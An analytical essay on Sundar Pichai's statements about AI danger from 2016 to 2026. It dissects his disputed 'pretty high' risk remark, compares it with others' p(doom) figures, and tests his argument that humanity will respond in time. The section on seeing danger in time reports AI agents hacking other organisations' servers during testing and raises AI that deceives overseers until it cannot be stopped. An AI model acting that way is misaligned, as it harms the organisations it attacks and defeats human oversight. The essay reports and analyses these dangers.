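# Sundar Pichai's public statements on the danger of AI, 2016 to 2026

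## What Pichai said about AI and its dangers from 2016 to 2023

In June 2025 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the underlying risk of an AI catastrophe was "actually pretty high", and that he trusted humanity to avert it. Pichai grew up in India, joined Google in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015. Since 2019 he has also run Alphabet, the company that owns Google. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998 as a search engine. By 2023 it handled 90 percent of the world's internet searches and its software ran 70 percent of the world's smartphones, according to CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis had co-founded. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its research group Google Brain to form Google DeepMind, which builds the company's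 most advanced AI models.

Google DeepMind aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary. The technology site VentureBeat described the laboratory's ambition as a machine intelligence with "human-like versatility and superhuman scale", which goes beyond matching people. Superintelligence is AI far better than people in nearly every field. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity or civilisation. People who quote such a figure usually have loss of control in mind, where a system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it, but a catastrophe that somebody causes on purpose would also count. Most public talk of AI's dangers concerns smaller harms: deliberate misuse, biased decisions, lost jobs, and deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of real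 people. Nearly all of Pichai's early warnings were about these smaller harms.

### "AI first", then fire and electricity

As chief executive, Pichai first presented AI as a change in how people would use computers. He told an analyst on Alphabet's earnings call for the first quarter of 2016 that he expected a move "from a mobile-first world to an AI-first world" (TechRadar, *Beyond smartphones*, 2016). A few days later, he explained the phrase to stockholders in *This year's Founders' Letter* (Pichai, 2016). The "device" would fade away, and the computer, whatever its shape, would become an assistant that helps people through the day. He wrote that AI already let Google's customers search by voice, translate web pages and find photographs of people hugging. He also called humanity the "ultimate winner" of the match that March in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a master of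 the board game Go. He expected AI to help with climate change and cancer diagnosis later.

Pichai named no danger of AI in the letter. The nearest thing to a caution is a promise that Google's services would respect people's privacy and protect their data. That October, in *A personal Google, just for you*, Pichai (2016) wrote that the previous ten years of computing had been mobile-first and the next ten would be AI-first. He again did not mention misuse, bias, jobs or loss of control. Little can be concluded from these omissions, because he wrote the letter for investors and the October piece to launch a phone and a speaker, and few executives list hazards in a product launch.

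Pichai first made a comparison he has repeated ever since on 19 January 2018, on stage in San Francisco with Kara Swisher of the technology site Recode and Ari Melber of the broadcaster MSNBC. He said AI was one of the most important things humanity was working on, "more profound than, I don't know, electricity or fire". Swisher interrupted to say that fire was pretty good. According to Vator, Pichai answered, "But it kills people, too," and said people had learned to harness fire but had to overcome its downsides. He added that it was fair to be worried about AI.

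The comparison therefore included deaths from the start, although they came up only after an interruption. Reporters transcribed the exchange slightly differently. In *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* (Prakash, 2023), Pichai ends with "we have to be concerned about it", which is perhaps slightly stronger than Vator's version. He did not say in either version how AI might kill anyone. Fire can do harm through arson, by accident, or by spreading when nobody wants it to, so the comparison could cover both misuse and loss of control.

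Pichai did discuss the danger to jobs in some detail that evening. Swisher asked how Google would prepare people whose professions AI might automate, and VentureBeat quoted Pichai's reply that the education people received when young would no longer last a lifetime. The next generation, he said, would have to keep learning. When Swisher asked whether a few large companies should control something so important, he objected to the premise, saying that Chinese and European firms were also advancing AI and that governments were spending far more than Google.

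Five days later, at the annual meeting in Davos, Pichai went from calling AI "one of the most important" things to "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on", according to the World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018). He also raised a military danger, saying that countries should work together to "demilitarize AI", and he wanted international cooperation on the scale of the Paris climate agreement. The article contrasted him with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had warned that AI could wipe out mankind. In the remarks it quoted, Pichai talked about cheap, clean energy and the five years his family had waited for a telephone, but did not address Hawking's warning.

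### Fears he called legitimate, and the rules he asked for

In 2018 some Google employees resigned over a contract with the US Defense Department for software that could tag vehicles and buildings for military drones. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out, among other things, surveillance systems "violating internationally accepted norms". On 11 December, the day he testified before Congress, he told The Washington Post that concerns about harmful applications of AI were "very legitimate". In the same report, which NDTV carried in full, he said the technology industry had to realise that "it just can't build it, and then fix it".

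According to the Post's account of that interview, Pichai held that technology companies must ensure that AI with "agency of its own" does not harm humankind. The quoted phrase goes further than anything he had said before and describes loss of control, or something close to it. But only those four words are certainly his. The reporter wrote the rest of the sentence, and the article doesn't quote him at enough length to show how likely he thought such a system was or how it might cause harm. The Post also wrote that his assessment of the risks "parallels" that of critics who worry about surveillance and misinformation. Summaries of the interview often present these as Pichai's own fears, which is a stronger claim. Pichai himself talked about autonomous weapons, where he thought industry restraint was most essential, and briefly mentioned bias. The reporter brought up job losses as background.

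In 2018, Pichai said companies should address AI's dangers by regulating themselves. He said it was hard to regulate a technology in its early days, and pointed to the first years of genetics research, when biologists set their own limits on where the work should go.

Thirteen months later, in *Why Google thinks we need to regulate AI*, an article for the Financial Times, Pichai (2020) wrote that there was "no question in my mind that artificial intelligence needs to be regulated". He argued that companies such as Google could not just build promising technology and let market forces decide how it was used. He named deepfakes and "nefarious uses of facial recognition" as real concerns, and recalled that the internet had made misinformation easier to spread. He mentioned bias, mass surveillance and human rights violations when describing Google's principles. He did not mention jobs, autonomous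 weapons or AI with agency of its own. The list is shorter and milder than the one from December 2018, so his public alarm did not rise steadily from year to year.

He proposed modest regulation. He wrote that governments could build on existing laws, such as Europe's data protection regulation. He thought current frameworks were a good starting point for medical devices, but that self-driving cars would need new rules. In every field, he wanted regulators to be "proportionate" and weigh potential harms against social opportunities. He also wrote that AI could improve billions of lives and that "the biggest risk may be failing to do so".

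Pichai repeated this message in Brussels on 20 January, in a speech to the Bruegel think tank. Lawmakers were then seriously considering limits on AI, as PBS's *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020) noted, and some journalists suspected that his support for rules was self-interested. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) observed that Silicon Valley executives were embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms". TNW's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) likened his article to a "preemptive strike". The article gives some support to this suspicion, since nearly every sentence in favour of rules comes with one about keeping them light, but someone who sincerely thought AI both useful and moderately risky would write much the same article. On 22 January he was in Davos again, where he repeated his earlier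 comparison of AI with fire almost word for word, as Bloomberg's *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) reported.

### The *60 Minutes* interview of April 2023

Pichai's fullest early statement on the dangers came on 16 April 2023, on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The company OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT the previous November, and in March Google had answered with a chatbot of its own, Bard. About two weeks before the broadcast Pichai had declined to commit to the six-month halt that the pause letter proposed, as Mollman (2023) reported. (The Future of Life Institute had organised that open letter, which asked laboratories to stop training their strongest models for half a year.)

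The interviewer, Scott Pelley, asked whether society was prepared for what was coming. Pichai said that in one sense it was not, because institutions think and adapt more slowly than the technology evolves, and "there seems to be a mismatch". This danger is different from misuse, since laws, schools and employers that adjust too slowly can leave people badly off even if nobody abuses the technology. But Pichai also said he was optimistic because he had never seen so many people worry about a technology so early in its life, an argument he relied on much more two years later.

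In the transcript published by CBS News, Pichai also discussed several specific harms. He said AI would disrupt the jobs of "knowledge workers", and Pelley, in his narration, gave writers, accountants, architects and software engineers as examples. Pichai said disinformation would become a much bigger problem because anyone could easily make a fake video of him or Pelley saying something they had never said. Chatbots also made things up. When James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, asked Bard about inflation, it recommended five books, and CBS found days later that none of them existed. Pichai said that every model had this problem, that nobody in the field had solved it, and that whether anyone could was "a matter of intense debate".

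Pichai also spoke openly about how little the builders of these systems understand them. People in the field call this a "black box", he said, because "you can't quite tell why it said this, or why it got wrong". A chatbot's program adjusts itself as it learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, so engineers don't write its answers or the rules behind them, and they can only partly inspect the result. When Pelley pressed him on having released such a system to the public, Pichai replied, "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either." That is true, but it is a weak defence, because societies have long experience of human minds, and have courts, contracts and police forces for when they go wrong, whereas Bard had been open to the public for less than a month.

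CBS illustrated the point with a Google program that, Pelley said, had adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh without being trained on it. Claims like this helped start an argument about what chatbots can really do, which AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) covered. Pichai was more careful than the narration. He said that some people think the programs merely repeat what they have seen online while others see new abilities to reason and plan, and he recommended humility. His admission about the black box does not depend on which view is right.

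The two most quoted remarks from the interview are missing from the broadcast transcript. Pelley's question about what keeps Pichai up at night appears in a separate clip, CBS News' *Google CEO shares his concerns about AI*. Bloomberg's *Google CEO Warns Against Rush to Deploy AI Without Oversight* reports Pichai's answer, that it was urgent to deploy AI in a beneficial way and that "it can be very harmful if deployed wrongly". He said the technology was moving fast and nobody had all the answers yet, and added, "So does that keep me up at night? Absolutely."

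"Deployed wrongly" refers to people causing harm by releasing a system too early or using it for a bad purpose. CBS understood Pichai this way in a companion article, which Slashdot's *How Google's 'Don't Be Evil' Motto Has Evolved For the AI Age* (2023) excerpted. The article attributed his sleepless nights to Google's technology "being deployed in harmful ways", then immediately discussed malevolent users, disinformation campaigns and deepfakes. His words do not support reading the remark as an early confession of fear about extinction, though someone who came to it after June 2025 might take it that way.

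The Guardian, in a report that Jago News republished, began by saying that Pichai had called for a global framework similar to the treaties on nuclear arms. City A.M.'s *How AI is proving a virtual nightmare for Google boss* put it much the same way. Further down, the Guardian reported that Pichai was asked whether "nuclear arms-style frameworks could be needed" and replied, "We would need that." He agreed without visible reluctance, but on this evidence he did not bring up the comparison himself. He also did not say which feature of arms control he had in mind, and inspections, limits on numbers and bans on testing would each mean something different for AI.

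In the broadcast, Pelley summarised what Pichai wanted as economic regulation of AI, legal penalties for people who abuse it, and international treaties on its safety. Pichai also raised "alignment", the field's name for the problem of building AI systems whose behaviour fits human values. He thought that social scientists, ethicists and philosophers should work on it alongside engineers, and that the questions were "not for a company to decide". Alignment is the part of AI research most concerned with losing control of AI systems, but Pichai described it as a matter of values and morality and did not say in the broadcast what a badly aligned system might do.

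### The extinction statement, and what had changed by May 2023

Six weeks after the broadcast, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hassabis and Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic. Pichai's name is not on the list. This is weak evidence of what he believed, since he may have disagreed with the statement, had lawyers who objected, or never been asked to sign. But Hassabis and Legg's signatures show that leaders of Google's main AI laboratory were willing to sign a public statement about the risk of extinction two years before Pichai spoke to Fridman.

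That month, Pichai himself spoke about jobs and regulation. He told The Verge that he expected "big societal labor market disruptions", as Prakash (2023) reported on 12 May. This was more pessimistic than his response to the same concern in January 2018, when he had pointed to lifelong learning. His urgency was also new, as was his admission that Google's engineers could not fully explain their own product. His calls for regulation had expanded from proportionate, sector-by-sector rules to agreements among nations.

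Other parts of Pichai's position had hardly changed. Fortune (2023) reported on 23 May that he had again called AI the "most profound technology humanity is working on" and again asked governments to regulate it. He still expected the benefits to outweigh the harms, and still described those harms mainly as things people would do with AI or fail to prepare for. He told *60 Minutes* that AI would "for sure" one day be far more capable than anything before it, but in none of these interviews did he say how likely it was to end in catastrophe.

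## The June 2025 remark that the risk is "pretty high"

About three quarters of an hour into a podcast episode released on 5 June 2025, Lex Fridman brought up the "ridiculous concept of p(doom)", with AGI and then superintelligence as the cause, and put his own figure at about 10 percent. He asked Pichai whether he ever thought about this kind of long-term threat and what his number would be.

Pichai's earlier warnings had mostly concerned fake videos, lost jobs and careless deployment. He could usually answer a general question about danger by talking about those, but not a question about p(doom). Pichai replied "for sure", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, and said he had always felt that people must think actively about AI's risks and work very hard to harness it. He added that p(doom) came up once in a while in Google's micro kitchens, the snack areas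 for its staff. He said an organisation can achieve almost anything if its people all march towards one goal, but it is very tough to organise all of humanity that way. Still, he thought that if p(doom) is actually high, humanity would at some point unite to lower it.

Pichai then said that the risk is "pretty high," the remark people have quoted ever since. He gave no figure at any point in the exchange, and Fridman did not ask again. Fridman called the answer "really, really, well put" and moved on to the probability of doom without AI. He argued that people have other ways to destroy themselves and that AI might save them from some of these, and Pichai agreed.

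### Several versions of one sentence

Pichai began the sentence by saying he was optimistic about "the p(doom) scenarios", but transcripts differ on what he said next. In the main text of Fridman's transcript, he goes straight on to say that he thinks the underlying risk is "actually pretty high", and then that he has a lot of faith in humanity. A highlight from the episode at the top of the same page includes the words "but that doesn't mean" before "I think the underlying risk". Two transcripts from other companies also include those words. Speak AI's *#471* is raw machine output. CEOInterviews.AI's *#471* (2026) is much tidier but gives some of Pichai's lines to Fridman and dates the interview to July 2026, more than a year late. Eleven days after the episode, the news site Axios quoted the sentence in *Behind the Curtain* with an ellipsis where the transcripts differ.

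| Version | What follows "scenarios" | Closing remark about faith in humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Lex Fridman Podcast, main text | "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | Present |
| Lex Fridman Podcast, opening highlight | "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | Present |
| Speak AI | As in the highlight, but with "ai" in place of "high" | Present |
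| CEOInterviews.AI | As in the highlight | Missing |
| Axios | "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high" | Paraphrase only |

Pichai almost certainly spoke the extra words. The two outside transcripts contain different mistakes elsewhere (Speak AI's software transcribed "p(doom)" as "freedom" in one place), so neither seems to be a copy of the other. Both are unlikely to have mistakenly added a phrase that also appears in Fridman's highlight. According to a warning on Fridman's page, people made its transcript and it may have errors.

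Somebody probably cut "but that doesn't mean" from the main text while cleaning it up. A few minutes earlier, when Pichai is talking about labels for AI-made video, Speak AI's version has him saying that society has to figure out "how do we we need some system", dropping one sentence and starting another. Fridman's version leaves out "how do we". Whoever prepared it was evidently removing false starts, and may have taken "but that doesn't mean" for another. That person had presumably listened to Pichai's voice, which gives that judgment some weight, but whoever prepared the highlight kept the words and put a full stop after "high".

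### Admission or denial

If Pichai broke off after "mean", he was about to say something like "that doesn't mean we can relax", but instead said outright that the risk is pretty high. If the words are one complete sentence, he said nearly the opposite, that nobody should take him to think the risk is high.

The case for reading the remark as a denial is stronger than one would guess from the press coverage. This reading takes the words as they stand, without assuming a break that no transcript marks. It also fits his clause a few sentences earlier, "if p(doom) is actually high," which leaves open whether it is high. When he repeats "actually," he could be clarifying that arguing from a high risk doesn't mean he believes in one. That would be a sensible clarification for the head of a large company to add.

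The words on either side don't fit a denial well. "That" most naturally refers to Pichai's optimism, and nobody would infer from a man's optimism that he thinks the risk is high, so there was nothing for him to deny. People usually say "I'm optimistic, but that doesn't mean" when they are about to admit a problem. The closing remark, "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", also makes sense after an admission, because he would be saying that the risk is high but people will deal with it. After a denial, it is hard to see what the "but" would contrast with, since someone who has just said that the risk is not high hardly needs faith in humanity to overcome it. CEOInterviews.AI's version leaves out the closing remark, so its readers cannot notice this.

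His delivery gives a little more support to reading this as an admission. Speak AI's transcript includes the stammer near the start of the sentence, "I I will I I I think", so he had already restarted it before he reached the disputed words. Or he may have dropped a "don't" and meant that his optimism doesn't mean he *doesn't* think the risk is high, which would also be an admission.

The remark is therefore more likely to be an admission, perhaps much more likely. But that is an inference from a muddled sentence in a long conversation, and the transcripts don't support quoting the remark as a plain statement.

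Neither Pichai nor Google seems to have publicly corrected the quotation. Axios printed it again, with the same ellipsis, in *Amodei on AI* in September 2025, which it might not have done if Google had objected. But the lack of a correction is only weak evidence that the quotation is accurate. Google would have gained little by announcing that its chief executive did *not* consider a catastrophe likely, and doing so would have drawn attention to the remark again.

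Only the recording can settle whether Pichai paused after "mean", whether he started again at "I think", and whether he said a faint "don't" that everyone missed. If he ran straight through to "high", the denial becomes much more plausible. Even a perfect recording would not show how large a risk he meant by "pretty high". One person might use the phrase for a risk of 2 percent, given what is at stake, and another only for a risk above 50 percent.

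### How "underlying risk" became the probability of doom

The trade publication PPC Land presented the remark as an admission before Axios did. On 8 June, in *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025), it reported that Pichai had "acknowledged" a pretty high underlying risk, and it left out the disputed words without an ellipsis. It also credited him with a four-stage mechanism and cited the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, in support. Pichai mentioned neither in his answer about p(doom).

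But later writers took the quotation from Axios, where an ellipsis replaces the five words "that doesn't mean I think". Axios kept the "but" before those words. The main text of Fridman's transcript has no "but" at that point, so the Axios reporters probably worked from the recording, or from a version that includes the extra words, and chose to cut them. The cut is defensible if they heard a stumble. Still, they didn't indicate that the missing words could reverse the meaning, and they introduced the quotation by saying that Pichai had "conceded" it. They did also report his view that humanity would rally as the risk rose.

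Headline writers then dropped the word "underlying", which changed the meaning. The underlying risk is the risk before counting any extra effort that alarm would provoke. A person's p(doom) is normally an overall estimate that takes this effort into account. Suppose the underlying risk were 30 percent and frightened people would prevent nine out of ten such catastrophes. P(doom) would then be 3 percent. Pichai said in every version that he was optimistic about the p(doom) scenarios. So even if he did admit to a high underlying risk, he did not say that p(doom) was high.

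Okemwa's *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom*, an article for the technology site Windows Central, called that probability "pretty high" in its headline, which also said Pichai was banking on humanity to rally. The article took the quotation from Axios, including the ellipsis, and called the catastrophe "imminent", although Pichai had given no date. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista went further with the title *El CEO de Google confesó que la IA destruirá la civilización* ("Google's CEO confessed that AI will destroy civilisation"), although the article itself reports that he specified no figure. Yet the newspaper translated his conditional as "si el riesgo fuera realmente alto" ("if the risk were really high"), which in Spanish suggests that the risk probably isn't high.

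The wording kept changing as others repeated it. iGotOffer's *Sundar Pichai fairly high risk that AI could destroy civilization*, on a small blog, puts "fairly high" and "self-regulating mechanism" in quotation marks, where Pichai had said "pretty high" and "self-modulating aspect". His words appear to have been translated into another language and then back into English.

Some later coverage treated unrelated remarks by Pichai as warnings of AI doom. He told the BBC that no company was going to be immune, and Inside Telecom's *Google CEO Believes ‘Nobody Is Safe’ from AI Doom Theory, Tells BBC* presented this as a warning about the existential dangers of advanced AI. Pichai was almost certainly talking about a collapse in AI investment. It would be strange to single out companies in a warning about the end of humanity, and the article itself soon turns to the billions going into data centres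 and to investors chasing profits.

### The figures other people give

Several of Pichai's peers have put a number on the risk. In June 2025 Axios reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put it at 10 to 25 percent and that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, put it as high as 20 percent. Fridman's 10 percent is at the bottom of Amodei's range. That September Amodei told Axios that he really hated the term p(doom), but he gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they go really, really well.

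The figures had barely changed a year later. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), whose list does not include Pichai, still put Musk at around 20 percent and Amodei at 10 to 25, and added Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10 to 20. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, was at 99.99 percent. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI scientist, gave no percentage but thought doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

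Pichai's "pretty high" is hard to compare with Musk's and Amodei's numbers, although Axios encouraged the comparison by quoting the three men within a few lines of one another. The numbers do not all measure the same thing, because, as Axios noted in 2026, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Amodei's "really, really badly" could cover all of these and more. If Musk and Amodei are estimating how things will turn out, the comparable part of Pichai's answer is his optimism, and he put no number on that or on the risk. He could agree with Amodei about the underlying risk and still have a much lower p(doom), or he could think both were small.

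### When he expects AGI

Fridman's scenario starts with AGI, so it matters when Pichai thinks AGI will arrive. A few minutes earlier, Fridman had asked him whether it could happen by 2030, and Pichai said his sense was "slightly after that". He recalled that DeepMind's founders had talked in 2010 about a 20-year time frame, which would put AGI slightly earlier than his own estimate.

He preferred another term for the AI of the time, "artificial jagged intelligence", which he thought might have come from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. By "jagged" he meant that the systems made dramatic progress but still failed at trivial tasks, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry". He saw glimpses of AGI when a car from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove him through a crowded San Francisco street, but other things made AGI look far off. He said he almost felt the term didn't matter,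 because by 2030 people would be dealing with the consequences of this progress "in a big way", both good and bad.

He sounded less sure in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed and dated to the day the Fridman episode came out. Chang asked whether we might never reach AGI. "Oh, it's entirely possible", Pichai said. He expected a lot more progress, but said that technologies sometimes hit a temporary plateau, and he did not think anyone could be sure the field was on "an absolute path to AGI". He used Waymo again, this time to make the opposite point, saying that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while the machines were still "quite far from a generalized technology".

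These two answers are compatible, because Fridman wanted a best guess and Chang asked what was possible. A person can expect something in the early 2030s and still admit that it may never happen. But read separately, the two interviews give quite different impressions of how confident Pichai was.

He gave a wider range in May 2026 on the technology podcast Hard Fork. He said he could not predict with certainty whether AGI was three to five years away or five to ten, but the progress of the previous one or two years had made him feel it was "on the closer side than not" (transcript in CEOInterviews.AI, *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, 2026). Counting from the interview date, those ranges are 2029 to 2031 and 2031 to 2036. "Slightly after 2030" falls about where they meet, so he may have moved his estimate forward by a year or so, or not at all.

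Pichai's tone did become more confident about the direction of the field. In 2025 he said nobody could say for sure that it was on the path to AGI, and in 2026 he said there was "inevitable progress towards AGI happening". The change is smaller than it looks, since progress towards AGI can be inevitable even if AGI never arrives. He also told the hosts that he had long understood where the technology was going, or he would not have turned the company towards AI ten years earlier. On this evidence, he grew somewhat more confident because of what he had seen in between, but did not change his mind about the date.

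He also explained why he kept playing down the term AGI. Even if AGI were ten years away, he said, the technology would be far more powerful in three years, and he did not want anyone to conclude from a distant date that "you don't need to act or prepare". He had told Fridman nearly the same thing about 2030. He was not expressing indifference when he said the term doesn't matter, though he didn't say on either occasion how to prepare.

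The Hard Fork hosts had noticed that Demis Hassabis talked about AGI in Google's keynote that month and Pichai did not. Pichai answered that someone who runs one of the largest companies in the world, with a responsibility to society, might choose different language from other people. He was referring to AGI, but he is presumably at least as careful when he talks about catastrophe, so his public statements may understate his private fears.

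## Why Pichai expects humanity to avert a catastrophe

Pichai told Fridman that he was optimistic about p(doom) because humanity would act if the danger were great. He called this tendency "self-modulating", meaning roughly that a large enough risk sets off the effort that reduces it, much as heat trips a thermostat. Written out in full, his response argument has five steps:

1. The underlying risk of a catastrophe is high.
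2. If the risk is high, people will at some point recognise it.
3. Once they recognise it their interests will align, because a catastrophe would hit everyone.
4. People whose interests align can solve almost any problem they work on together.
5. So the final risk will be much lower than the underlying risk.

Pichai did not lay out the argument this neatly. In 2025 he said only that humanity would be aligned "at some point", without explaining how people would find out about the danger, and the reason in step 3 comes from earlier interviews. The dispute over the wording of his "pretty high" remark matters little here, because he introduced the argument with an "if", and someone who thought the risk was low could accept everything after step 1.

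Pichai bases step 4 on his experience of running a company, but he made a large concession in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview when he said that humanity is much harder to organise. A company has a chief executive who can set pay and dismiss people. Humanity has nobody in that position, so people would have to cooperate out of fear of the catastrophe instead. Fridman agreed that people come together "as the threat becomes more concrete and real", a condition that Pichai had left out.

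### The comparison with climate change

Pichai had been comparing AI with climate change for years. According to Harris (2020), he called himself a technology optimist in a session at Davos on 22 January 2020 and said that safety could not come from "one country or a set of countries" working alone. South China Morning Post's *Tech CEOs in Davos dodge issues by warning audiences about AI* quoted the remark and criticised executives for asking for rules on AI rather than on their own companies. Verdict reported the same comparison, and added that early work by the European Commission, the United States, the OECD and the G20 encouraged him, though he thought it had to become much more specific.

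In 2020 Pichai had compared AI to climate change to argue that countries ought to cooperate, and by March 2023 he was using the comparison as a reason to expect that they would. Hard Fork co-host Kevin Roose asked him how likely it was that a more advanced AI could destroy humanity. Pichai gave no figure and spoke of a "spectrum of possibilities". He then said he was hopeful because AI, like climate change, affects everyone, and predicted that "the collective will come over time to tackle all of this responsibly". Fortune (2023) called this "dangerously rose-tinted" a week later.

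He gave a third version on Hard Fork in May 2026, after the hosts cited a New York Times poll in which about 16 percent of people called AI mostly good and 35 percent mostly bad. Pichai said the anxiety was natural and partly healthy. Democracies need engaged citizens who make their preferences known, he said in *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work*, and "that's what causes action in society". In this version, unlike the 2025 one, worried voters push governments to act. But this mechanism works only in democracies, which excludes China, where some of the strongest AI developers are based.

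### An illustration with numbers

A simple formula shows how someone can consider the risk high and still be optimistic. The formula and figures are illustrative and not Pichai's.

final risk = underlying risk × (1 − chance of a timely response × share of the risk it removes)

Suppose the underlying risk is 40 percent, and there is a 75 percent chance of a timely response that would remove two thirds of it. Three quarters of two thirds is one half, so the expected response halves the risk to 20 percent. A person could sincerely call 40 percent "pretty high" and still feel optimistic, although many people would find 20 percent terrifying.

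| Chance of a timely response | Share of the risk it removes | Final risk, from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | two thirds | 20% |
| 75% | 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 90% | 7.6% |
| 99% | 98.5% | about 1% |

Even a perfect response leaves a 10 percent risk if there is a one-in-four chance that it never comes or comes too late. To lower the final risk to 1 percent, the chance of a timely response multiplied by the share of the risk it would remove must reach 97.5 percent, so neither can be lower than that. For comparison, the Montreal Protocol, often called the most successful environmental treaty ever made, has phased out about 98 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Humanity would need a response about that thorough and would have to be almost certain of getting it. Pichai's optimism depends on both quantities, and he has not publicly estimated either.

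The formula also treats the chance of a response as fixed, whereas Pichai thinks it rises with the danger. If the chance of a response instead equals the underlying risk, and a response always works, then an underlying risk of 10 percent falls to 9 percent, 50 percent falls to 25 percent, and 90 percent falls to 9 percent. On these assumptions, the final risk is highest when the underlying risk is in the middle of the range, because the danger is substantial but a response is still far from certain. People also react to the risk they perceive, so if a 50 percent risk looked like 5 percent, the chance of a response would be only 5 percent and the final risk would be 47.5 percent.

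### Seeing the danger in time

The argument therefore depends heavily on step 2. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* separates failures of detection from failures of action, where people knew the risk but delayed or weakened their response. For AI, it warns mainly of detection failures, because systems could cross dangerous thresholds before anyone with authority recognises it. A system that can deceive its overseers would make detection harder, since it might behave well until nobody could stop it.

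The best reply is that weaker systems will probably misbehave first, while people can still correct them. AI policy researchers call such an event a warning shot, meaning a limited disaster or near miss that alerts the world to a larger danger. Incidents in the summer of 2026 gave this reply some support. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a similar case in August, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). People found out about all these cases, and none caused a catastrophe. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control.

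But a warning has to persuade people who were not already worried. Some observers pointed out that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had disabled some of the guardrails, so a sceptic can blame the test rather than the model. Experts also remain divided. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review published that October, found only "weak plausibility" for most components of a loss of control. It also noted that South Korea's AI safety institute treats loss of control as part of its job, while its American counterpart concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity. With experts and safety institutes still divided over the danger, humanity as a whole is some way from agreeing on it.

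People can also fail to learn from a warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's superintelligence book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories do not work out exactly why a model misbehaved, but retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. The page leaves open whether major warning shots will come, but argues that society is not ready to make full use of them.

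### How fast a response would have to be

Even a clear warning helps only if there is time to act on it. Chemists proposed in 1974 that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, thirteen years after the chemists' proposal. Thirteen years after Pichai's 2023 interview would be 2036, the last year of the widest range he has given for the arrival of AGI.

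Governments can move faster. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, they agreed on two treaties within five months, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and could draft them. But those treaties dealt with notifying other countries of an accident and helping them afterwards, and did not make any reactor safer.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that if AI took over AI research and progress sped up sharply, there would be less time to adapt. Pichai takes the premise seriously. He told Fridman that AI was capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In May 2026 he said the field was not there yet in the way people describe it. Asked then whether there was a plan for when it got there, he said responsible laboratories would consult well beyond their own staff and that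 "we all have to avoid race conditions". He did not say whom they would consult or who would stop the race. Two weeks after predicting a collective response in 2023, he had told *60 Minutes* that institutions adapt more slowly than the technology. His prediction is compatible with that view only if institutions catch up before the danger peaks, and he has not explained why they would.

One answer is to prepare the response before the emergency. The 2026 paper recommends faster institutions and ready-made emergency plans, including plans for a loss of control. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions what a suitable emergency plan would be and how a warning shot could lead to useful changes. Preparation is probably the right answer to the problem of speed, but it changes Pichai's argument. He expects alarm to make people do the work, and somebody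 would now have to do it before most people are alarmed.

### Shared danger and the incentive to race

In step 3, the claim that everyone has a reason to help prevent a catastrophe doesn't follow from the claim that a catastrophe would hurt everyone. A country that slows its AI industry bears all the losses from doing so but shares the added safety with every other country, so each country does best if the others slow down and it doesn't.

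*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper, makes the stronger claim that a warning shot alone would not stop a race to AGI. In a simplified version of the reasoning, winning the race is worth W, coming second is worth S, and a disaster with probability p does harm D to every player, whoever wins. Leading is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, and following is worth (1 − p)S − pD. The difference between them, (1 − p)(W − S), is the advantage of leading. Since D cancels out, a warning shot that convinces everybody that D is enormous does not change the incentive to lead.

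It can even make matters worse. If each developer believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, a larger D gives it a stronger reason to get there first. President Trump's remarks in September 2026 resemble this reasoning, although he denied the danger altogether. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* that Trump, when asked about extinction, said he had no concerns and that he worried about the "very bad position" the United States would be in if it did not win.

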